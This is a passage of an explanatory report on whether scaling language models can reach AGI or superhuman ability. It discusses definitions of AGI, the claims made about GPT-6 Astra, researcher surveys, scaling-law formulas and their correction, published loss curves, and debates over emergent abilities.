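# Can scaling deep learning reach general or superhuman intelligence? The arguments from scaling laws, brain size, the body and emotion

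## What "scaling", "general intelligence" and "superhuman" mean in this dispute

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train large neural networks on data instead of writing out rules by hand. Its best-known products are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers have improved these for years largely by making them bigger, with more connections, more text and more chips. Some researchers expect this approach to lead to machines that match people across the whole range of thinking, and then to machines that surpass them. Others hold that something essential is missing, and have suggested a grasp of how the physical world works, the ability to learn from little experience, a body, or emotion. Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. "Scaling" covers at least three different claims and "general intelligence"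 at least four, so two people can disagree while believing much the same thing.

### How a language model works

A neural network is a web of simple computing units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it arrived on, adds the results and sends a new number onward. These adjustable weights are the network's parameters. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, in the late 1950s, according to the news outlet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Modern networks are much larger. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion.

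The parameters start out more or less random, and a training program corrects them. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For an LLM, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average error over many such predictions. Developers call this stage pretraining. The text itself contains the right answers, so people don't have to label them, and pretraining can use most of what people have ever put online.

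Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and the training program makes behavior that earns a reward more likely. In early systems the rewards came mostly from people rating answers, but increasingly they come from automatic checks on tasks with a clear right answer, such as programming problems and mathematical proofs. Transformer credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but says most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. When training ends, the developers freeze the parameters and release the model.

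All of this takes compute, which researchers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Running a network takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and training takes about three times as many. Many recent models, however, use only part of the network for any one token. A model with a trillion total parameters and 50 billion active ones can store about as much as any other trillion-parameter network, but it uses only about 100 billion operations per token, as a 50-billion-parameter network would. The "size" of such a model can therefore mean either its total or its active parameter count, which in this example differ twentyfold.

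### Three claims that share a name

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that enlarging present deep-learning systems is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. Most of the disagreement is about how much besides scale is needed, which "nearly enough" leaves unspecified.

The strongest form of the hypothesis, called *pretraining alone* in this report, is that a large enough network trained to predict enough text will become generally intelligent without further invention. A more moderate position, *scale plus refinement*, is that developers also need to keep improving the methods they already use, for example with cleaner data, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before an answer. Other researchers believe that neural networks will reach general intelligence, but only once somebody finds an architecture or a way of learning that present systems lack. This report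 calls that position *new principle*.

The best-known critics of scaling mostly belong in that last camp. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said before he left the company, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The design he is building, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is itself a neural network, so his remark is hardly a verdict on deep learning, though people often quote it as one. His network predicts a compressed summary of what comes next, whereas an LLM predicts the words themselves. LeCun wants to pair it with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at Google DeepMind until 2026, has raised over $1 billion for a company that aims to train systems by trial and error without any human text to imitate. This approach differs sharply from the way LLMs are trained,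 but it is still deep learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose 2012 work did much to start the race for scale, describes the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that has now given way to an "age of research again, just with big computers".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, is further from the mainstream and rejects all three claims. He compares an LLM to a net that more data and parameters can make denser without closing every hole, and wants to combine language models with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit concepts and rules. Transformer interviewed or quoted all of these people, and the title of its article is a reminder that several of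 them have investors who will profit if scaling stalls, though the laboratories that profit if it continues are no more impartial.

*Pretraining alone* no longer describes what the leading laboratories do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits the system to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (alignment being the effort to make a model do what people intend). An argument that refutes *pretraining alone* may therefore not apply to the laboratories' actual approach.

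The other is that the border between *scale plus refinement* and *new principle* is unclear. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra uses a technique called opaque recurrence, which makes its reasoning harder for researchers to follow. This could be called a refinement or a new architecture. If enthusiasts call every success a refinement and sceptics call every change the missing ingredient, no result could count against either side. A workable rule is that a change is a refinement if it fits within the existing sequence of next-token pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, and a new principle if it replaces that sequence. By that rule, Astra's recurrence is a refinement, while LeCun's and Silver's programmes would be new principles.

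### Generality, level of ability and four definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for the goal, and it combines two properties that can vary independently, generality and level of ability. The science journalist George Musser illustrates the difference with two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models could barely hold a conversation, but people could ask them about almost anything.

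"Superhuman" can describe ability in a single domain, as with a chess program, or across many. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* defines artificial superintelligence as exceeding human ability across virtually all tasks. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complaining that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or else consciousness, which is different from both. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who took up the term AGI when the field was out of fashion, always expected machines to pass the human level without stopping, because he regards that level as "an arbitrary point".

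Definitions of AGI stress different properties. Agüera y Arcas stresses breadth. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because LLMs could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Another common definition requires a system to match human performance across the range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* sets a higher standard, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

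OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, defines it by skill at learning. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill people can, just as efficiently as they do.

A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. If a company trained ten thousand separate programs, each for one occupation and none able to learn another, together they might outperform people at most paid work and so satisfy the charter. They would not meet ARC Prize's definition at all. A system that could learn any new game or trade as quickly as a bright teenager, but knew no trade yet, would meet ARC Prize's definition but not the charter's.

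### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 chips. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. He was more hedged when asked whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, saying "I think it might be about this model". He also said, in Android Authority's account, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but he did not declare it for the company and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) is firmer than the article supports, since the article quotes Brockman leaving readers to decide for themselves.

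Whether he was right depends on the definition, and the four give different answers.

On breadth Astra passes without difficulty, as did its predecessors. That makes breadth a poor reason for announcing a new era in September 2026.

If general intelligence means skill at learning, the evidence that Astra has it is strong, but the testers still declined to draw that conclusion. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal test setup that carried forward only its own notes. With a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and reported that it had not.

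Even so, the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and the world does not. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores between 97% and 100%. The same table shows that a high score on one test need not mean a high score on another. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and 2.55% on the third.

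Efficiency also depends on what one counts. ARC Prize counts actions inside a game, but Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet first. Astra is not close to meeting that standard.

Astra looks further from meeting the economic definition than its benchmark records suggest. OpenAI's own results give it 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Both were large advances on the previous model. Neither result includes a human score for comparison, so they cannot prove that people do better, but they are lower than one would expect from a system that already outperforms humans at *most* valuable work. The charter's definition also does not exclude physical work such as nursing or plumbing.

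A single ordinary failure is enough to refute a claim of human-level performance across the board, so the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the claim. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told the Australian magazine Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that the phrase "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or using which tools. She argued that no benchmark score could establish the claim until someone specified these. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed, but added that the term still mattered to a company that needed to raise money.

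If Astra did qualify, it would vindicate *scale plus refinement* but not *pretraining alone*, because it was built through heavy reinforcement learning and changes of method as well as an increase in size.

### What researchers said when polled

The most quoted poll on scaling comes from a study of the field's future published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and only 19% worked in corporate research, where most of the scaling happens. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions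 on reasoning and 31% those on robots and embodiment, so the 76% may well be based on far fewer than 475 answers.

The question covered all "current AI approaches", not only language models. A respondent who read "scaling up" strictly was judging greater size without new methods, which is *pretraining alone* extended to every existing technique. LeCun and Silver could both answer "very unlikely" and still train neural networks. Someone who believed in *scale plus refinement* could answer either way, depending on whether they thought "scaling up" included the refinements. The poll therefore cannot support Sascha Brodsky's claim in *Beyond big models*, written for IBM, that most of those surveyed think deep learning alone is not enough. Another question in the AAAI survey provides closer evidence. When asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, 61.8%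 said half or more, so some of the 76% were probably closer to Cao's position than to LeCun's.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own, much larger survey, with 4,260 usable responses from people who had written AI papers. It was published in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024. It included a question on whether AGI is inevitable. In April 2025, Tech Brew (2025) published figures from what appears to be the same survey, with the same three top concerns. In those figures, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question didn't specify a date or a method, so the answers don't test any of the three scaling claims.

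It is still informative when compared with the AAAI result. If the two polls had reached the same people, at least 27% of them would have had to believe both that AGI is coming and that scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce it. That is the *new principle* position or something near it, which the headline figure of 76% does not show. Both polls closed well before Astra and the other models of 2026 appeared, so they record what researchers expected of much weaker systems.

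## Scaling laws and the record of falling prediction error

Supporters of scaling usually point to a measurable trend, which is that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, text and compute. Researchers have known the rough shape of that curve since 2020, but leading laboratories seldom published where their own successive models fell on it until OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in late 2026.

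### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson", published in March 2019, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program, got a quick improvement, and then lost to somebody who used a general method and far more computing power. In chess, researchers who had tried to encode what grandmasters know lost to the deep search of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical learning displaced hand-built models of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and he named search and learning as the methods that keep improving as computing power grows.

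People often cite the essay as an argument for scaling LLMs, but it supports that argument less well than its reputation suggests. A handful of cases, picked with hindsight, may help a researcher choose what kind of method to pursue, but they aren't enough to predict how far a particular method will go. LeCun and Silver could accept the whole essay and still reject *pretraining alone*. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models might end up being overtaken, like the losing methods in his essay, because they rely so heavily on what people have already written.

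The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the bolder claim in "The Scaling Hypothesis", a 2020 essay about GPT-3. OpenAI had made GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 with few other design changes, yet it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do. Gwern argued that once engineers have an architecture that makes good use of extra compute, larger networks will keep developing more sophisticated behavior because that becomes the easiest way to reduce the remaining error. A network that has mastered spelling and grammar can improve only by learning facts, and later only by something like reasoning. Gwern's argument is both that prediction will keep improving and that general ability will come with it, but the scaling laws bear directly only on the first claim.

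### Computing the error

Researchers calculate a model's loss from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the method with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for each of the other tokens based on the text before it. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

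Suppose a model predicting "I really like chocolate" one token at a time gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, 2.30, is the loss, or log-perplexity. Exponentiating the loss gives the perplexity, which here is 10. The model would have the same perplexity if it had chosen among ten equally likely tokens at each step, giving each correct token a probability of 0.1.

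A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Doubling the probability of every correct token lowers the loss by 0.69, whatever the starting probabilities. If the model gives any correct token a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be as capable as you like. So a high loss doesn't strictly prove that a model is weak, though developers who are trying to lower the loss have no reason to build such a model.

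### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They trained many networks, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that loss followed a power law. With enough data, each tenfold increase in parameters cut the loss by about 16%. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, mattered little.

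Kaplan's team also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five and a half times larger and use less than twice as much text. OpenAI broadly followed this approach with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had estimated the losses of short training runs from midway through longer ones, before the step size was reduced as it usually is toward the end of training. This made training on less text look worse than it was. To test their advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla,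 a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on most tests.

They summarized their results in a formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the error due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these errors are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large network trained on unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. For example, no reader can be sure which word comes after "My sister's name is".

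The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.08 and the data penalty is 0.16. Adding these to E gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. If N and D were both ten times larger, the penalties would shrink to 0.04 and 0.09, and the predicted loss would fall to about 1.81. Both totals are calculated from the unrounded penalties.

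Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the improvement of 0.12 requires a hundred times as much compute. Another hundredfold increase would bring an improvement of only 0.06. Returns diminish because each hundredfold increase roughly halves the remaining distance to the floor, but the formula contains no point at which progress stops.

### A correction to the floor

The published constants were wrong. In "Chinchilla Scaling" (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. The DeepMind constants fitted those points badly. The stated margins of error were also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu's team estimated that justifying them would have taken over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. The new fit gave a floor of 1.82, with A =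 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss with the 2022 constants | Loss with the 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two sets of constants agree fairly well for models of the size that DeepMind had trained, but diverge for larger ones. For a model ten times larger, with ten times the text, the 2022 constants give a loss of 1.81. That is slightly below the corrected floor, so on the 2024 constants no model of any size could reach it. The correction left the practical advice intact and brought the formula into line with the equal growth that Hoffmann's team had found by other methods. But it is a good reason to distrust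 long extrapolations, because a small change in how somebody fits a curve to existing models can move the floor by more than the next hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss.

Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla recipe closely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are now up to a hundred times "overtrained" by its standard, meaning that they are trained on far more text for their size than the recipe recommends. Developers do this because smaller models cost less to run. With the 2024 constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss on about 3.6 trillion tokens. It would cost some 30% more to train but half as much to run, which is worthwhile for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

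### OpenAI's record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models, the networks after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most AI methods as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki calls the predictor a compressor, which is equivalent because predicting a text well makes it possible to store it in less space. He published the figures to persuade other developers to adopt loss as a common measure and to agree on limits based on it.

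The chart begins with GPT-3.5 at about 0.99. GPT-4 is at about 0.91, and the best models of 2026 are under 0.8. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 45%. The chart's values can all be far below Chinchilla's supposed floor because a floor applies only to one kind of text cut into tokens in one particular way, and OpenAI measured its models on computer code, which is more repetitive than ordinary prose.

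Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the 13 models and estimated from the data where the lines meet. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

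If a scaling law's constants stayed fixed and compute grew steadily, the curve would flatten instead. So something changed at OpenAI around the beginning of 2026, unless the bend comes from how the company made its measurements.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that it might be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's concern and doubts that it is right, but adds that OpenAI admits the held-out set (text kept out of training so that no model could memorize it) is small. The small sample matters less than it would in an opinion poll, because all 13 models were tested on the same code, and any unusually hard files are hard for all of them. The greater danger is that one company's codebase is unusual. For example, if recent models wrote part of that code, later models might predict it more easily than code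 written by people, and the drop would exaggerate the progress.

Ord's more specific objection is that developers have recently put more emphasis on code in training, so a chart of losses on code may show little more than a change in the training data. Patel and Han had made the general point in September, two months before OpenAI's post. They thought it obvious that loss on one fixed dataset couldn't show which of two models was better if the models were trained on different bodies of text. For example, a model trained on programming manuals will predict programs better than a model trained on novels.

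Ivanov has the best available evidence on this. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their base models' loss on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, all dating from after the models' training. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his conclusions about the models' abilities hardly changed when he swapped one for another. He infers that OpenAI's choice of code doesn't matter much.

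The strong correlation is only partly reassuring, because it means that the models that did well on code also did well on prose. The loss on code could still have fallen twice as far as the loss on prose, as Ord's objection would suggest. Ivanov also did not test any OpenAI models. His result makes it unlikely that all of the 2026 improvement is specific to code, but the factor of seven could be smaller for ordinary text, for which OpenAI has not published the same chart.

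OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one, and two models predict it equally well, each with a total error of 910. The older model has an error of 0.91 per token and the newer one about 0.96. Researchers can remove this effect by dividing the total error by the number of characters or bytes in the text, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

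If OpenAI didn't adjust for the new tokenizer that came with GPT-4o in 2024, the newer models look worse than they are, and some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 is an artefact. The steep part is harder to explain this way, because the tokenizer changed long before the bend. That explanation would require a second change, with the opposite effect, at the time of the bend.

Another reason for doubt is that other measures show no bend. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, rose at about its usual rate through early 2026, and so did METR's own index. Techkoll describes a METR research note of December 5 that offers a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use a long run of output, such as several pages of reasoning before an answer, and this skill can improve while the base model's loss stays the same. For example, Lorica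 (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On this account, reinforcement learning kept the indexes rising while pretraining did not improve, and better pretraining contributed some of the rise in 2026. The METR researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, but it shows that a steadily rising index and a bent loss curve can both be correct.

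### Catching up or speeding up

If most of the bend is real, it can be read in at least two ways. Mowshowitz takes the record as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), written under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. A model with the internal name Spud followed around March 2026, and Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. That would be long enough for the company to fix its problems, apply the improvements it had saved up, and start using computing power it had acquired but not yet devoted to a large pretraining run.

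The timing matches, since METR's fit places the bend in February, and the size is plausible. At 0.156 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.12 between February and November. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, so two delayed steps of that size arriving together would more than account for that drop. Over the whole record, the loss fell by roughly 0.2 in about four years. That average of 0.05 a year is twice the pace of the slow period and a third of the pace of the fast one.

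gw doesn't claim to have proved any of this, and calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". It deserves that status. It relies on events that OpenAI's own president described, and it doesn't require anything new to have happened to the rate of discovery. Its weakness is that "two years of research" is Brockman's phrase for a product his company was about to sell, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of the gain was waiting in a drawer.

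Anthropic's record provides some independent support. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from the first Claude model to the latest internal ones. Readers can compare only its shape with OpenAI's, because each company used its own data and units. The loss falls over time in both charts. Techkoll relays METR's reading that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was nearly flat.

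This is what one would expect if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic did not. A general acceleration is still possible, since Anthropic's curve also seems to steepen a little and OpenAI's recovery could be masking a wider speed-up. The two explanations make different predictions because a backlog eventually runs out. If OpenAI's loss is still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, gw's backlog explanation will have failed. If the rate has returned to 0.05 or less, the seven-fold acceleration will look like an artifact of where the bend was placed in the fitted line.

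### Has pretraining reached a plateau?

Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later, and that almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Anyone who saw OpenAI's internal loss chart in late 2025 would have had some reason to think that pretraining was finished, and Sutskever's remark about the end of the age of scaling fits the mood of that period.

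Even then the chart contained a counterexample. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was much larger than the models around it, and Mowshowitz makes an exception for it. Its loss was about the same as that of the later GPT-5.5. When OpenAI did build a bigger network, the error fell roughly as the formulas predict. The company then returned to smaller models that were cheaper to run. From GPT-5.3 onward the loss fell again, and GPT-6.2's loss is far below GPT-5.2's. Raschka, who had insisted through 2025 that pretraining was merely boring, took the record as confirmation.

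He has good grounds. OpenAI's models have gone well past the limit that sceptics said pretraining had reached by 2025, and Anthropic's curve has no long flat stretch. But the record doesn't show how much compute the improvement took. Raschka would still like to see the same chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. Leaving them out is a serious omission for the argument about scaling, because a scaling law relates loss to parameters, data and compute, not to calendar dates.

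The omission affects both the flat and the steep parts of the curve. A company that learns to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute has made great progress, but a chart of loss by date would show no improvement. Such gains may explain some of OpenAI's flat years. The steep drop of 2026 could come from much larger training runs, from better data and algorithms, or from both, and it is evidence for scaling only if larger runs contributed to it.

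The problem is worse because the floor is unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Suppose a hundredfold increase in compute halves the distance to the floor, as it roughly did in the Chinchilla example. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, the company could have achieved the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.80 with about four times the compute and no new ideas. The same improvement would have taken about 140 times the compute if the floor is 0.7.

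## Whether better prediction becomes general ability

A falling loss supports the case for scaling only if better prediction brings wider ability. The usual argument that it does starts with how people produce text. They write down the results of calculating, arguing, diagnosing an illness or hunting for a bug, so their words depend on what they worked out first. A network can predict the common words from memory, but text is too varied for memory to be enough. Gwern argued that at some point the network has to do some of the working out itself.

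The text "4,817 × 363 =" should be followed by 1,748,571, and the line has probably never appeared online. A network that has only learned what multiplication problems look like might guess that the answer has seven digits and ends in 1, but it has to multiply to predict the digits in between.

The premise is that predicting varied text well enough requires modelling whatever produced it. Many kinds of human thinking produced most of the text, so a network with a low enough loss should have learned many kinds of thinking.

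The argument depends heavily on what counts as predicting "well enough". The premise is close to true by definition for a perfect predictor, but no real network is perfect, and a network's loss can fall without much gain in general ability. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are things like common words and closing brackets. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on hard reasoning. If learning to reason cut the average loss on those tokens from 3 to zero, the overall loss would fall by only 0.0003. The loss of OpenAI's models fell several hundred times as far between GPT-4 and the best models of 2026, and in principle better memory for the names of functions could account for much of that. Researchers therefore have to test whether prediction and ability improve together in real networks.

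Broadly, models with lower loss have been more capable. Pachocki's chart labels loss levels with achievements. From these labels, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That model's loss would be below about 0.8. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and often got school arithmetic wrong. Raschka finds it fascinating that a measure of next-token prediction still tracks perceived performance so well. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning over those four years, which would have raised ability whatever happened to the loss.

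### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. The term comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also solve all the others. Predicting the next word requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, even though the task is narrowly defined, like playing chess.

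Musser objects that this isn't how people work. Brain damage can leave someone unable to speak or understand words but still able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three such men in "Agrammatic but numerate" (2005). All three had severe difficulty with grammar but could solve arithmetic problems with brackets, whose nested structure is rather like that of a sentence.

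These cases show that an adult can reason without language. Agüera y Arcas's argument depends on a different claim, that a system can't become very good at predicting language without learning to reason. Fluency without much reasoning would count against that claim, and early language models often showed it. "Dissociating language and thought in large language models" (2024), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, separates formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using language to get things done. The models it reviewed were close to human level in formal competence but uneven in functional competence. So mastering language in the everyday sense is not AGI-complete, though predicting it to a much lower loss than those models reached might still be.

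Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs differ from brains because they have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. He adds that they can now use other programs for tasks they do poorly. Access to such programs is a good reason to expect useful systems, but a model's use of a calculator is no evidence that it learned arithmetic through prediction.

### Which ability arrives at which loss

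Even if lower loss reliably brings more ability, the loss curve doesn't show at what point a model becomes able to do arithmetic or write a proof. Researchers argued about this for several years under the name "emergent abilities."

Jason Wei and colleagues, in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Several smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on it, and nobody could have extrapolated from those scores the jump that came at 13 billion parameters.

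Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability p, and scores a point only when the whole answer is right, its chance of a point is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

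Schaeffer's team was right about the measurements, but their result is less useful for forecasting than it sounds. All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since one false step invalidates a proof. Forecasters can use the underlying smooth improvement only if they know in advance which quantity to track and how many steps the task will need.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues then brought loss back into the argument with "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024). On several tests, their models did no better than guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring. Models of different sizes crossed this threshold at about the same loss. This makes loss a better guide than size, but the researchers located the thresholds by watching models cross them. When OpenAI published its record, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has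 warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the vertical axis, as Mowshowitz reports, and no such forecast has turned up.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it can't measure what reinforcement learning adds later. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, which pair each model's loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

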